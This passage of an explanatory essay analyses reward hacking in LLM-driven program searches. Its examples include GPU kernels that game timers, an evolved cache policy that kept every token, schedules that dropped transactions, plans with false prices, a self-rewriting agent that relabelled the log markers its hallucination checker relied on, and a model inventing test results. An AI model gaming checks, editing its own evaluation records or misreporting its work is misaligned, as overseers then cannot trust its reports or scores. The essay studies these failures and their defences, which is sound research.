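After repairing the timer and adding their other defences, Li and colleagues reported a mean speed-up of 3.12x on KernelBench, compared with 18x before. The difference can't all be attributed to streams, because they also changed the training. Among other things, they limited how much a single very high reward could influence the model and had a second model inspect any kernel whose reward jumped. They also raised the number of test inputs from five to 1,000.

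The median speedup in the repaired version was only 1.42x. The mean is higher because of a few very large speedups, the largest being 120x. In a set of 250 tasks, one kernel with a speedup of 120x instead of 1x raises the mean by almost 0.5.

Sakana separately measured the effect of badly chosen tasks. In the September 2025 paper, Lange and colleagues ran a revised version of their search on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks and got an average speed-up of 3.13x. The average fell to 1.49x when they excluded the tasks they considered contaminated. They excluded a task if its outputs were all close to zero, barely changed between random seeds, were nearly uniform along one tensor dimension, or barely depended on the input. They also excluded a task if a language model judged its reference inefficient.

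That last criterion accounts for most of the exclusions. By a count of the published lists, 88 of the 200 tasks were contaminated, and the only fault in 62 of these was an inefficient reference. The fall from 3.13x to 1.49x is therefore not due to cheating alone.

One disputed task is to multiply a diagonal matrix, which has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal, by an ordinary matrix. The reference program builds the whole diagonal matrix and does a full multiplication. A faster program gets the same result by multiplying each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry. Lange and colleagues show a kernel that does this 51 times faster than the reference and call it an example of cheating. Li and colleagues present the same shortcut, with a 64x speedup, as one of their successes.

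Li and colleagues have the better case on whether the program improved, because the kernel is correct for every diagonal matrix. But most of the gain comes from an inefficiency in the reference that anyone who knows linear algebra could fix in one line of PyTorch, so the speedup is poor evidence of skill at writing kernels. Li and colleagues' 3.12x figure covers all 250 tasks, including this one, and would probably also fall under Sakana's exclusions.

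Sakana also built a replacement benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests kernels with several input shapes and sets of starting weights, and times them in more than one way. It also covers the backward pass, the calculations used to train a network. On the benchmark's twelve tasks, the company's search reached speed-ups of up to 2.5x in the forward pass and smaller ones in the backward pass. But kernels for two of the simpler operations lost performance on input shapes that the search hadn't used, while the kernel for a larger block of an image network kept its advantage.

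Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab repaired KernelBench. The lab credits METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, with filtering out 43 faulty tasks in an earlier study. It patched most of the faulty tasks, for example by moving a softmax that had always returned 1, and replaced those it couldn't fix. It also made many tasks larger, because dozens of them took only microseconds on an H100 and the fixed overhead of launching a kernel could exceed the calculation time. The running time of the ReLU task, which replaces negative numbers with zero, rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. The lab still recommends inspecting any high-scoring kernel by hand, because new exploits kept appearing after it had fixed the known ones.

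### Kernel searches in 2026

Exploits remained common in the first large benchmarks designed to catch them. *SOL-ExecBench* rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, using checks during the run and a language model that read the code. Most of the rejected submissions used lower precision, altered timers, extra streams or cached outputs. Rarer tricks included kernels that gave the right answer only once. The real share of exploits may be higher, because the 14.5% includes only those detected.

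*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) looked for exploits that remained after two repairs. The first lets the PyTorch reference use TF32, a faster and less precise format for multiplying matrices, so that a candidate can't win just by switching it on. The second adds a hidden test suite. Two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, then compared each kernel's code with the reference, and the audit confirmed six exploits. Some gained speed by producing incorrect results, so they must also have passed the hidden tests.

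Judges of this kind can read code that the tests never exercise, but they make mistakes. Sakana tuned language models to predict which kernels would fail, and the one for numerical errors was right 73% of the time on a balanced set of 30 kernels. The models in the 2026 audit are much newer, so this figure is weak evidence of their accuracy, but it is a reason to examine a judge's verdict more closely, as *KernelBench-Verified* did with case studies.

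*CANN Bench* (2026), for Huawei's Ascend processors, gives a candidate credit for speed only if its output is valid and the scorer can trace the measured time to the candidate's own kernel. A fast time doesn't count if the program calls a library kernel or moves its work outside the measured period. A kernel that does traceable work could still score well by using an approximation that takes less computation and stays within the output check's error tolerance.

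*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) tests kernels written in Triton, a Python-based language for GPU programming, inside the software that runs a complete language model. It scores them on the time to the model's first token, the time for each later token, and the accuracy of the model's answers. A stale result in one layer feeds into the next, so the errors soon lower the accuracy. Work on a hidden stream either delays the tokens or isn't ready when the next step needs it, which makes the output wrong. However, a complete model uses only some of the input shapes a kernel might receive, and it may tolerate small errors that would matter elsewhere.

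All these defences depend to some extent on knowing what an exploit looks like. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a more general method. It lets agents built on three frontier models improve code against one scorer, then evaluates the code on real tasks the agents never saw. If the first score rises while the second stays flat or falls, the agent has been optimizing the wrong thing, even if nobody has identified the exploit.

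## Evolving systems algorithms with language models

A scorer can check a GPU kernel by comparing its output with that of a reference program, but many problems in running large computer systems have no reference output. A database can process 300 transactions in any order, and a company can copy files between data centres along many routes. Engineers want an algorithm that finds a fast order or a cheap route. A scorer can measure the speed or cost, but it must also check that the answer is valid, for example that the order contains all 300 transactions. Such conditions are easy to leave out of a scorer because no engineer would think of breaking them. In two studies from 2026, language models wrote the candidate programs, some scorers lacked such a check, and invalid programs got the highest scores.

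### How AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve work

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) set the pattern for these searches. Its predecessor, FunSearch, evolved one function of at most 20 lines and used millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples.

The scorer is a function called `evaluate`, which returns one or more numbers (higher is better). Two comment lines in the user's starting program mark the beginning and end of the block that the search should change. The code outside the block connects it to `evaluate`.

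AlphaEvolve stores programs and their scores in a database. In each round, it draws a program to edit, called the parent, and several others as inspiration. It puts them all into a prompt with their scores and a note that the earlier programs did well. The language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage from the parent and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, scores the resulting child and adds it to the database.

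If the database kept only the highest scorers, it would soon fill up with near-copies of one program. To counter this, AlphaEvolve divides the programs among islands, which are populations that evolve mostly separately. It also borrows from MAP-Elites, which sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and keeps the best one in each cell. A short program with a middling score can then survive because it competes only with other short programs.

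OpenEvolve is an open-source engine with much the same design. The sample configuration in its documentation has 500 programs on five islands, and each prompt includes three of the best programs and two chosen for variety.

As in GenProg, programs with higher scores are more likely to have descendants. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only top-ranked correct programs return to the database. In practice, a program counts as correct if it passes whatever checks the evaluator runs.

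Novikov and colleagues write that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid incorrect suggestions from the language model, which is true of errors that `evaluate` can detect. In their best-known result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications instead of 49. The scorer rounded the numbers in each proposed procedure to the nearest integer or half-integer, so it could test the procedure exactly, without a tolerance that could let a small error pass.

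Other tasks have conditions that are harder to list in advance. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide it towards valid solutions.

### A cache policy that kept everything

When a language model reads a prompt, it stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. It uses them each time it writes a new token. With a long prompt, the stored keys and values, called the KV cache, can take up more memory than the model itself. An eviction policy determines which tokens' entries to delete to save memory once the model has read the prompt.

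In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to look for better eviction policies. Each task sets a compression ratio *r*, the share of the cache that the policy must delete. If the prompt has 4,096 tokens and *r* is 0.88, the policy may keep 491 of them.

In each candidate, the function `score_tokens` rates every token, and `select_tokens_to_keep` returns the positions of the tokens to keep. The scorer applies the policy to Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, and measures how well the model then does on part of RULER, a benchmark that mostly tests whether a model can find information in a long text. Higher scores are better, and the model scores 95.7 out of 100 with its full cache.

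This score does not count the memory saved. That would not matter if every candidate kept the same number of tokens, because they would then differ only in how well the model answers, but the scorer never checked that the numbers matched.

Poudel and colleagues started four searches of 500 rounds each. An earlier search from the same starting program had reached only 73.4, compared with 85.1 for the existing method ChunkKV. Two of the new searches produced policies that scored 95.6, almost as high as the model with its full cache. The researchers found this suspicious, inspected the tokens and saw that both policies had kept every token.

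The cause was a small change in the last line of `select_tokens_to_keep`:

```
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)[-k:]   # before
return np.argpartition(scores, -k)        # after
```

Here *k* is the number of tokens the policy may keep. The function `np.argpartition` returns the positions of all the tokens, rearranged so that the *k* with the highest ratings come last. The slice `[-k:]` then selects only those *k* positions. Suppose five tokens have the ratings 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2, and *k* is 2. Counting from zero, the function might return the positions 0, 4, 2, 3, 1. The policy then keeps tokens 3 and 1, which have the two highest ratings, but without the slice it would keep all five.

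The code that applied the policy used this list without comparing its length with the budget, so the model answered with its full cache and got nearly its full score. A policy that stays within the budget has almost no chance of beating that, since deleting part of the cache usually lowers accuracy. As with the leap-year function, the search only had to delete code, in this case five characters.

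One line in the scorer was enough to reject both programs:

```
assert len(kept_indices) == cache_budget
```

Poudel and colleagues also restored the slice in the two evolved programs and retested them on the full benchmark with *r* at 0.88. The programs' scores fell from 95.6 to 68.2 and 27.0. ChunkKV scored 69.2 in the same test, so neither search had improved on it.

The 27.0 may be partly a side effect of the exploit. Once a program keeps every token, its ratings no longer affect the score, so the search stops selecting for good ratings. But the other two searches did no better, with 28.9 and 20.6, so the exploit can't be the only cause.

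The repaired scorer treats a violation as invalid output and gives it no score. A penalty would have been riskier, because a policy that keeps the full cache scores so high that it could lose points and still outrank correct policies. The check also requires every position to be distinct and within the prompt.

Some policies keep or delete tokens in blocks of 20, so they can't always match the budget exactly. For these policies, the scorer requires a non-empty list of distinct positions inside the prompt, with the same length for every prompt in a batch. These conditions would also allow a policy that returns every position, so the protection depends on leaving the code that chooses the blocks unchanged. Poudel and colleagues propose an additional check for outputs that cover the whole prompt.

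### The same exploit at iteration 1264

For a longer search, Poudel and colleagues narrowed the marked block to the formula that rates the tokens, leaving `select_tokens_to_keep` outside it. They started three runs of 1,500 rounds, each with up to seven days of computing time. One finished and the other two stalled.

By iteration 1073, the best program in that run rated each token by a weighted sum of three measures of how much attention it and its neighbours received from the model. It scored 90.5 on a small sample of the benchmark and 90.7 on a larger one, close to the 91.2 scored by FRC, the best policy in the paper.

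By iteration 1264, another program had taken the lead with 96.1 and 95.6. Its rewritten `select_tokens_to_keep` also lacked the slice. The search weighted the two results by one quarter and three quarters, so the exploit led by 95.7 to 90.7.

The markers did not protect the function because they are ordinary comments. The version of OpenEvolve used in the study replaced whatever passage the model specified, even outside the marked block. Poudel and colleagues report that the default prompt also asked for improvements to the program without mentioning the markers, though elsewhere they describe it as asking for changes to the marked region. Earlier in the same run, another edit outside the block had cut a data structure from 22 fields to five.

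Google's own service may be stricter. Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* calls the code around the block "immutable boilerplate", but that phrase doesn't show how the service enforces this.

Poudel and colleagues propose a change of about ten lines that would make OpenEvolve reject edits outside the editable block. This would have stopped the program at iteration 1264, but not the first two exploits, because those searches allowed edits to the selection function. Checking the length of the list would have stopped all three, so that check was presumably not in use during the long run.

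The researchers discarded the program from iteration 1264 and reported the one from iteration 1073, which the search had not kept, as the result of the run. Since only one run finished, they treat it as suggestive evidence that a search can get from a distant starting point to a formula like FRC's, and they don't claim that it does so reliably.

FRC came from a separate search of 25 rounds, so the exploit doesn't undermine it. That search started from a formula that already scored about 91.2 and raised its score by about 0.2. With *r* at 0.88, FRC scored 84.6 on the full benchmark, 15.4 points more than ChunkKV.

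FRC works better on the benchmark than on some other tasks with long prompts. In a small test with multiple-choice questions about books, the model got 40% right with its full cache, 36% with a policy called ExpectedAttention that deleted 88% of the cache, and 10% with FRC. This is a different fault, since FRC keeps to its budget. The search was scored on finding facts in a text, which did not reward preserving what a model needs to answer questions about a whole book.

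### An audit of five scorers

The cache exploit came to light because two scores were almost exactly equal to a known ceiling. Many tasks have no such ceiling, so somebody has to look at what the winning program does. Oved and colleagues did this for five tasks in their audit. OpenEvolve and two related methods, EvoX and AdaEvolve, each ran 40 times on every task for 200 rounds, using the language model GPT-5-mini. That made 600 runs in all. The audit produced these results:

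| Task | What the program should do | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Order 300 transactions so that they finish quickly | A schedule with only 3 of the 300 | 3 of 120 |
| Cloudcast | Send data between cloud regions cheaply | A plan that sends nothing | 2 of 113 |
| Cloudcast | As above | A working plan with a false price | 2 of 113 |
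| PRISM | Schedule the work of serving language models | A server that answers 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Circle packing | Pack circles into a square | Nothing invalid found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn | Place points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible | Nothing invalid found | 0 of 120 |

Three of the five scorers therefore accepted programs that skipped most of the task. Cloudcast's also accepted a program that did the task and misreported its cost. (Its figures cover 113 runs because seven winning programs could not run again.)

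The scorers for the two geometry tasks check the output directly. The Heilbronn scorer, for instance, rejects a result if any point lies outside the permitted area. These tasks are useful controls, although the sample is too small to show that the difference arises because they are mathematical. A scheduling task's scorer could check just as simply that every transaction is present.

The PRISM failure was the most common but the easiest to remove. The logs already recorded what share of requests each program had served, so Oved and colleagues could exclude the bad programs without rerunning them. With any of the three search methods, choosing the highest-scoring program would have selected a server that left most requests unserved.

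### The schedule with three transactions

Transactions that use the same data can conflict, which forces one to wait for another. A good order reduces the waiting and so shortens the makespan, the time until the last transaction finishes. This ordering task comes from *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025), where OpenEvolve found an algorithm that cut the makespan by 34% compared with an existing method, SMF. The follow-up, *Let the Barbarians In*, reports a cut of 60%, so it was possible to improve on the existing method without gaming the score.

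The score is meant to reflect throughput, the number of transactions completed in a given time. If every schedule contains the same 300 transactions, the shortest makespan also gives the highest throughput. A scorer could then use the makespan alone, but this doesn't work if a candidate can leave transactions out.

Code for this task in *AIChilles* (2026), a paper on hidden weaknesses in evolved programs, shows how this could happen. The program builds a sequence and passes it to a function that calculates the sequence's cost. If the sequence is short, the cost is low.

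Suppose that a full schedule of 300 transactions takes 240 milliseconds and a schedule with only three transactions takes 48 (both times are invented). The full schedule completes 1.25 transactions per millisecond and the short one completes 0.0625, a twentieth as many. A scorer that assumes 300 transactions in both cases computes 6.25 per millisecond for the short schedule, five times the rate of the full one.

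The actual gap was about the same size. The exploit scored 21,277, while the best programs that placed all 300 transactions scored about 4,400.

### The plan that set its own prices

A Cloudcast program receives a map of a network, with a price for sending data over each link. It has to return a plan that delivers all the data to the right places at low cost. The scorer simulates the plan and adds up the cost, but it takes each link's price from the plan, not from the original map.

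Suppose a link costs 9 cents per gigabyte, so sending 100 gigabytes over it costs $9. If the plan lists that link at 1 cent per gigabyte, the simulator calculates a cost of $1. The data still arrives, and the route may even be a good one, but that cost is wrong. GenProg's deleted output file was a similar problem, because there too a candidate could change the information used to score it.

Oved and colleagues checked both kinds of exploit by running the programs again. For transaction scheduling, the logs held the scores but not the number of transactions in each schedule. The researchers therefore counted the transactions in the new output, since the original scorer would only have produced the same score again.

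The Cloudcast check counted how much of the required data arrived. This catches a plan that sends nothing, but not one that uses false prices and still delivers everything. Rerunning the program doesn't expose the false prices either, because it supplies them again and gets the same low bill. The faulty GPU timers had a similar weakness, since a second measurement repeated the first one's error.

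Oved and colleagues had to compare the links in the plan with the network given to the program to find the false prices. A scorer could avoid the problem by taking only the route from the program and looking up every price in its own copy of the network. The restriction on edits that *Let the Barbarians In* recommends would not help, because the program puts the false prices in its output and does not edit the scorer's code.

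### How an exploit spreads through a run

Exploits ranked first in few of the transaction-scheduling runs. In the worst run, though, the same exploit filled the top 69 places, and more than a third of all candidates had its score. One invalid program can spread this widely because of how these systems choose parents.

In the version of OpenEvolve that Poudel and colleagues describe, a program is more likely to become a parent if it has a high score or is recent. A child enters the grid if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the program already there. At intervals, each island passes some of its programs to a neighbour.

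Suppose an island has 20 programs. One is the cache exploit, which scores 95.7, and the other 19 are legitimate programs that each score 90.7. Suppose the search picks parents with probability proportional to exp(score/2), an invented setting that ignores how recent the programs are. The five-point lead makes the exploit about 12 times as likely to be picked as any one legitimate program, so it is the parent in about 39% of rounds. If four of its children, with the same exploit and score, replace legitimate programs, one of the five exploits is the parent in about 80% of rounds. The preference for recent programs would raise that share further while the exploit is new.

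Most children keep the exploit because an edit usually changes only part of the program. If an edit restores the missing slice, the child's score falls, and the child can't replace a cell's current program if that program still has the exploit.

The cache exploit also survives further editing unusually well. A bad change to the rating formula lowers an honest policy's score, but the formula has no effect in a policy that keeps every token, so the model can make it longer, shorter or completely different without lowering the score. Those changes can move the child programs into new cells of the grid, where they replace honest programs. The grid slows this process because an exploit can replace an honest program only by landing in the same cell. But OpenEvolve sorted these programs by length and by how much their code differed, and 69 programs with the same fault can still differ in both respects.

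An exploit can also spread through the prompt. Even when another program is the parent, the prompt may include the exploit among its examples, labelled with the highest score. The language model can then copy the relevant lines into a program that did not contain the exploit. Neither study measured how often this happened, so it is unclear how much of the spread came from copying rather than inheritance.

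In three transaction-scheduling runs, the exploit had filled the whole upper part of the archive, so Oved and colleagues could not recover the runs and had to leave them out of their comparison. For each of the other runs, they went through the candidates in order and re-ran one only if it would beat the best valid program so far. This took about six extra executions per run instead of 200.

A check during the search requires more executions if the scorer has to run each program again, but here the scorer already had the schedule and only needed to count its entries. With that check, an invalid schedule would never have entered the database or become a parent. An audit at the end can remove the false winner, but it can't recover the rounds used to edit it.

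### The comparison of methods after the audit

Oved and colleagues tested whether evolution is worth the extra tokens it uses. They compared each method with 8,000 programs that the same model had written independently. Researchers usually compare equal numbers of candidates, but this favours evolution. Its prompts contain the parent and several other programs, so each candidate uses 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample. An equal token budget therefore allows about six times as many independent samples as evolved candidates.

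The exploit distorted this comparison even more. Researchers typically run a search many times and report the best result, so one bad run in 40 can determine the result for the whole method. On transaction scheduling, the ratio of evolution's best score to that of independent sampling changed as follows, with equal token budgets:

| Search method | Ratio before the audit | Ratio after the audit |
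|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 5.06 | 1.02 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.14 | 1.02 |
| EvoX | 1.04 | 1.04 |

Before the audit, AdaEvolve appeared far ahead and EvoX came last. Afterwards, EvoX had the highest ratio because its 40 winning programs had all placed every transaction. But the margins of error overlap, so the corrected figures don't support any ranking of the three.

Removing false prices had a smaller effect on Cloudcast, where EvoX's ratio fell from 1.08 to 1.05. Across all 15 combinations of task and method, the mean ratio after the audit was 1.07. With the three inflated ratios put back, the mean would be about 1.35. Evolution's average advantage would then appear to be about 35% instead of 7%, almost entirely because of one schedule with three transactions.

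After the audit, evolution beat independent sampling by at most 5% in 12 of the 15 combinations. In the other three, all on Heilbronn, it led by 23 to 28%. These figures may understate evolution's advantage, because the comparison stopped at a budget where sampling had nearly levelled off on most tasks and evolution was still improving.

The advantage also depends on the language model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the three systems tasks, evolution won by an average of 30%, and by more than 50% on Cloudcast. Three winning Cloudcast programs again misreported their price. On transaction scheduling, all 118 winning programs that Oved and colleagues checked had placed every transaction. But the scorer would still have accepted a schedule with only three transactions, so finding no invalid programs with one model is weak evidence that a scorer is sound.

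## A coding agent that removed the markers its score relied on

The searches that produced the cache policies and schedules in the previous section did not change their own code. In 2025, researchers let a coding agent rewrite its own code. In one experiment, that code also wrote the log that the scorer read, and one rewrite got a perfect score by changing what it logged.

### An agent that edits its own code

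A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program around it. The program gives the model tools, such as a command line, and passes their results back. Improving this program can therefore improve the agent without changing the model.

The idea of a program that improves itself is older. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system, DGM, starts with one simple agent that can run shell commands and edit files. Each iteration then has four steps:

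1. The search picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few children.
2. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes a new feature.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The scorer runs the new agent on coding tasks. If the agent still works and can still edit code, it enters the archive, even with a lower score than its parent.

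The agents can't change the archive or the rule for picking parents.

Over 80 iterations, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Some of the new features were useful, such as a tool that replaces one piece of text instead of overwriting a whole file. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as the starting agent, even though that run had never scored agents on Polyglot. An exploit of SWE-bench's scorer would be unlikely to raise the Polyglot score.

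### False reports of tool use

The agents in the SWE-bench run used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To use a tool, the model sends a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding program runs the tool and returns the result. When the conversation grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote both the request and the result as plain text, and no tool ran.

Zhang and colleagues give an example from a task on Django, a Python web framework. Claude wrote that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained why such a short time was to be expected, but no test had run. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which took part in the project, the invented log became part of the conversation, so the agent later treated its changes as tested.

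The researchers then used DGM to look for a way to stop these false reports, which they call hallucinations. They ran it for 150 iterations with a new score that measured only how well an agent avoided them. Each agent worked on three SWE-bench tasks, because an agent that hallucinated in one task would probably do so in others.

### How the markers exposed a false report

Whenever a tool ran, the agent's code wrote special markers into the log next to the tool's name, input and result. Claude had no reason to write these markers itself. If they appeared in its plain text, it had imitated a tool report without using a tool, and the checker counted this as a hallucination.

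Each task was worth up to two points. An agent earned the first if the log contained no hallucinations, and could then earn the second by using tools in every call to Claude. Without the second point, an agent could have got full marks by never using or mentioning a tool. The final score was the average over the three tasks.

The checker's verdict depends on the logging code as well as on what Claude does:

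| What Claude does | Markers in the logging code | Markers in Claude's text | Checker's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the tests | Present | None | No hallucination |
| Invents a test report and copies the markers | Present | Found | Hallucination |
| Invents a test report | Removed | None | No hallucination |

The checker can't distinguish the last case from the first because it counts missing markers in Claude's text as a good result. It would also miss an invented report if Claude happened to leave out the markers while the logging code was intact.

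### The variant with a perfect score

Node 96, one of two agents that stood out, scored 1.67, or five of the six available points. Its ancestors had first improved the logging so that the agent could tell whether a tool had run. They then tried several remedies, including one that deleted a tool report from Claude's output if no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues count node 96 as a partial solution with no exploit. Deleting the report helps if it stops the agent from relying on an invented result, but if it only cleaned up the text that the checker reads, it would be an exploit too.

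Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. In simplified form, the second of these made the following change to the logging code:

```
log.append({TOOL_USED_MARKER: tool_name})             # before
log.append({"tool_invocation": {"name": tool_name}})  # after
```

The full change treats the tool's input and result in the same way. Claude went on inventing tool reports after the change, but the checker no longer found any markers in them. A programmer who saw only this edit could easily mistake it for tidying up, because all the information is still in the log under new labels and a comment in the code describes the new version as a structured format.

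The edit doesn't fully explain why the agent earned the second point on each task, which required tools in every call. The agent may have used the tools, or that check may also have passed for lack of evidence.

Zhang and colleagues had told the agent not to change the markers. They had also hidden the checking functions from it during self-modification, because they had seen more exploits when the agent could read them. But the agent could still see the markers, which were in the code it was supposed to improve. Nothing rejected an agent that ignored the instruction, so the instruction had no more force than the prompts against cheating on GPU kernels.

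None of this shows that the model meant to defeat the checker. An agent trying to stop false reports would naturally start by changing the logging code, as node 96's ancestors also did.

The researchers could trace the exploit because the archive records each agent's parent and the exact change to its code. Sakana AI says this record made the problem easy to detect, but that preventing it needs more work. Node 114 was also an easy case because there were only two changes to read. If nobody had read them, node 114 would have won the run. It would also have been more likely to be picked as a parent, so the new log format could have spread through the archive as the three-transaction schedule did.

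### Eurisko's heuristic H59

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program developed at Stanford in the early 1980s, had already gamed its own records. It searched for new concepts and heuristics, or rules of thumb, in fields ranging from set theory to a naval wargame. It stored each one as a record with named slots. One slot, Worth, held a number up to 1,000 that reflected how useful the record had been. Other things being equal, Eurisko chose to run heuristics with a higher Worth, so this number worked much like a score.

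Eurisko also recorded where its ideas came from. In Lenat (1981), the log of a March 1981 run shows a task to find examples of perfect squares with the note "CreditTo H7", which names a heuristic. At first, every record named Lenat as its creator. The journalist George Johnson writes that the names of heuristics gradually replaced Lenat's as Eurisko produced more of its own concepts.

These entries were ordinary data that heuristics could edit. Lenat (1983) recalls in *EURISKO* that H59, one of the first heuristics the program created, soon reached a Worth of 999, though nobody could see why it was so good. Close monitoring showed that whenever a conjecture of high worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers and so got credit without discovering anything.

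Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally set aside a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. His account is one paragraph long and includes no code, so it is weak evidence of how well the fix worked.

Protection has to cover the list of discoverers as well as the code that converts credit into Worth. Otherwise, H59 can still write its name into the list, and the protected code will reward it. DGM had the same gap. Its checking functions were protected and worked as intended, but the agent's own code produced the log.

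### Why more tests would not have helped

Suppose *b* is an agent's behaviour on a set of tasks. The score is then

*s* = check(record(*b*))

where "record" is the code that writes the log and "check" is the function that reads it. In the leap-year example, the faulty function behaved wrongly for a year that nobody had tested, and adding that year to the tests would have exposed it. Node 114's edit changes "record". Once the log contains no markers for Claude to copy, "check" finds no hallucination whatever the agent does.

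Running node 114 on 300 tasks instead of three would therefore have produced 300 clean logs. Held-out tasks would have the same weakness if their scorer read the same log. More tests would not have restored the trusted output file that GenProg's patch deleted, or the SHA1 hash that Claude changed in the decompilation project.

The scorer would have caught node 114 if it had rejected any log without markers for the tool calls that took place. But the agent's code writes the markers, so a later rewrite could add them where no tool had run. A log kept by the sandbox, the isolated environment where the commands run, would be safer if the agent couldn't edit it. Zhang and colleagues mention a related option in their safety discussion, an unmodifiable part of the system that could evaluate the rest and halt it.

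### What later self-rewriting agents changed

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), DGM's direct successor, made more of the agent editable. In DGM, a fixed procedure turned the benchmark logs into instructions for the next change. *Hyperagents* let the agent rewrite that procedure too. The researchers kept the evaluation protocol fixed, and in the main experiments also the rule for picking parents, but they write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to change both.

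*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by its clade, meaning the agent and its descendants. This would be little protection against a change like node 114's, because the descendants inherit the altered log and their scores would be inflated too.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) argues that a fixed criterion leaves these systems open to reward hacking and to benchmarks that become too easy, so its method lets the search improve the evaluators as well. A new evaluator replaces an old one only if it does well against known correct answers that don't depend on any evaluator. This leaves less to protect, but the search must still be unable to edit those answers or the record of the comparison.

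*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that searches for a better coding agent without testing any candidate on benchmark tasks. ELITE raised an agent's result on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 85.6%. In the same comparison, DGM reached 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, but both took several times as long. Because ELITE's search doesn't use a benchmark score, a rewrite can't gain an advantage in the search by inflating one. Whatever guides the search instead could still be wrong, and the final evaluation still needs a trustworthy record.

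Some studies also keep the final evaluation separate from the agent. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026), a separate scorer tests the saved version from each iteration on held-out data after the run ends, so the result doesn't rely on the agent's own account of its work. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026), found that in 73.8% of GPU kernel optimizations and 46.8% of algorithm optimizations, only the score visible to the agent improved.

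A fixed outer scorer doesn't stop an agent from damaging its own records. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) used a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, to inspect the published code changes of several such systems. The model flagged at least one problem in 63.1% of DGM's iterations and 73.6% of those in *Hyperagents*. About 30% of the problems flagged in DGM were in code that records versions, results or decisions, the same kind of code that node 114 changed.

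The audit behind these percentages counts any edit that breaks one of seven conditions, whether or not the edit raised a score, so they are not rates of reward hacking. One condition, for example, is that a record must match the event it describes. In a test with planted edits, the auditor found 74.9% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 6.3% of the harmless ones. At that false-alarm rate, an iteration with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent. The true rate may be lower, because Wang and colleagues designed the harmless edits to resemble the bad ones.

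The flagged edits also tended to stay. The final best agents carried an average of 3.5 of them in DGM and 5.2 in *Hyperagents*, and some dated from the first ten iterations in runs of 80 to 100 iterations. Wang and colleagues call for evaluation channels that agents can't tamper with and for continuous auditing. Auditing alone would leave gaps, since GPT 5.6 Sol, the model that found the most planted edits, still missed about 13% of them.

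## Why wrong rewrites outscore correct ones

Random edits to C code, a genetic search over bug fixes and an agent that rewrites itself have little in common as search methods. Yet in each of them, a program that didn't do its job at some point got a better score than one that did. The six cases compare as follows ("best" means lowest for the permuter and STOKE, highest for the others):

| Case | What the score measured | What the designer wanted | The gap | Is the best score safe to trust? | How the error came to light |
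|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuter | Similarity of two instruction listings | C that compiles to the original bytes | Harmless register changes can cost more than a lost call | Yes, if the bytes also match | A user read the code |
| STOKE | Wrong output bits on tests, plus estimated running time | A faster program with the same behaviour | Speed can pay for wrong bits, and the tests omit inputs | Only with an equivalence proof | A solver found a counterexample |
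| GenProg | Tests passed | A repaired program | Few tests covered the faulty feature | No | Outsiders reran the patches and compared outputs |
| GPU kernels | Measured speed-up, after an output check | The same calculation, done faster | Stale memory and work outside the timed period | No | Outsiders ran the published kernels |
| Cache policies and schedules | Accuracy, or time to finish | Accuracy on a memory budget, or all the work done sooner | Nobody counted the tokens or transactions | No | A suspicious score, or a recount of the output |
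| Self-rewriting agent | A log without copied markers | No invented tool reports | The agent's own code wrote the log | No | Researchers read the code changes |

Only the permuter's best score is enough to show that a rewrite is correct, because it means the two files are identical. STOKE also requires a proof. In the other four cases, a wrong program could rank first and stay there.

STOKE's own solver can reject a bad rewrite. In the other cases, people had to look at something the score left out, such as the code or the full output. Poudel and colleagues had a suspicious score as a clue, but they still had to inspect the retained tokens.

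### Five mechanisms

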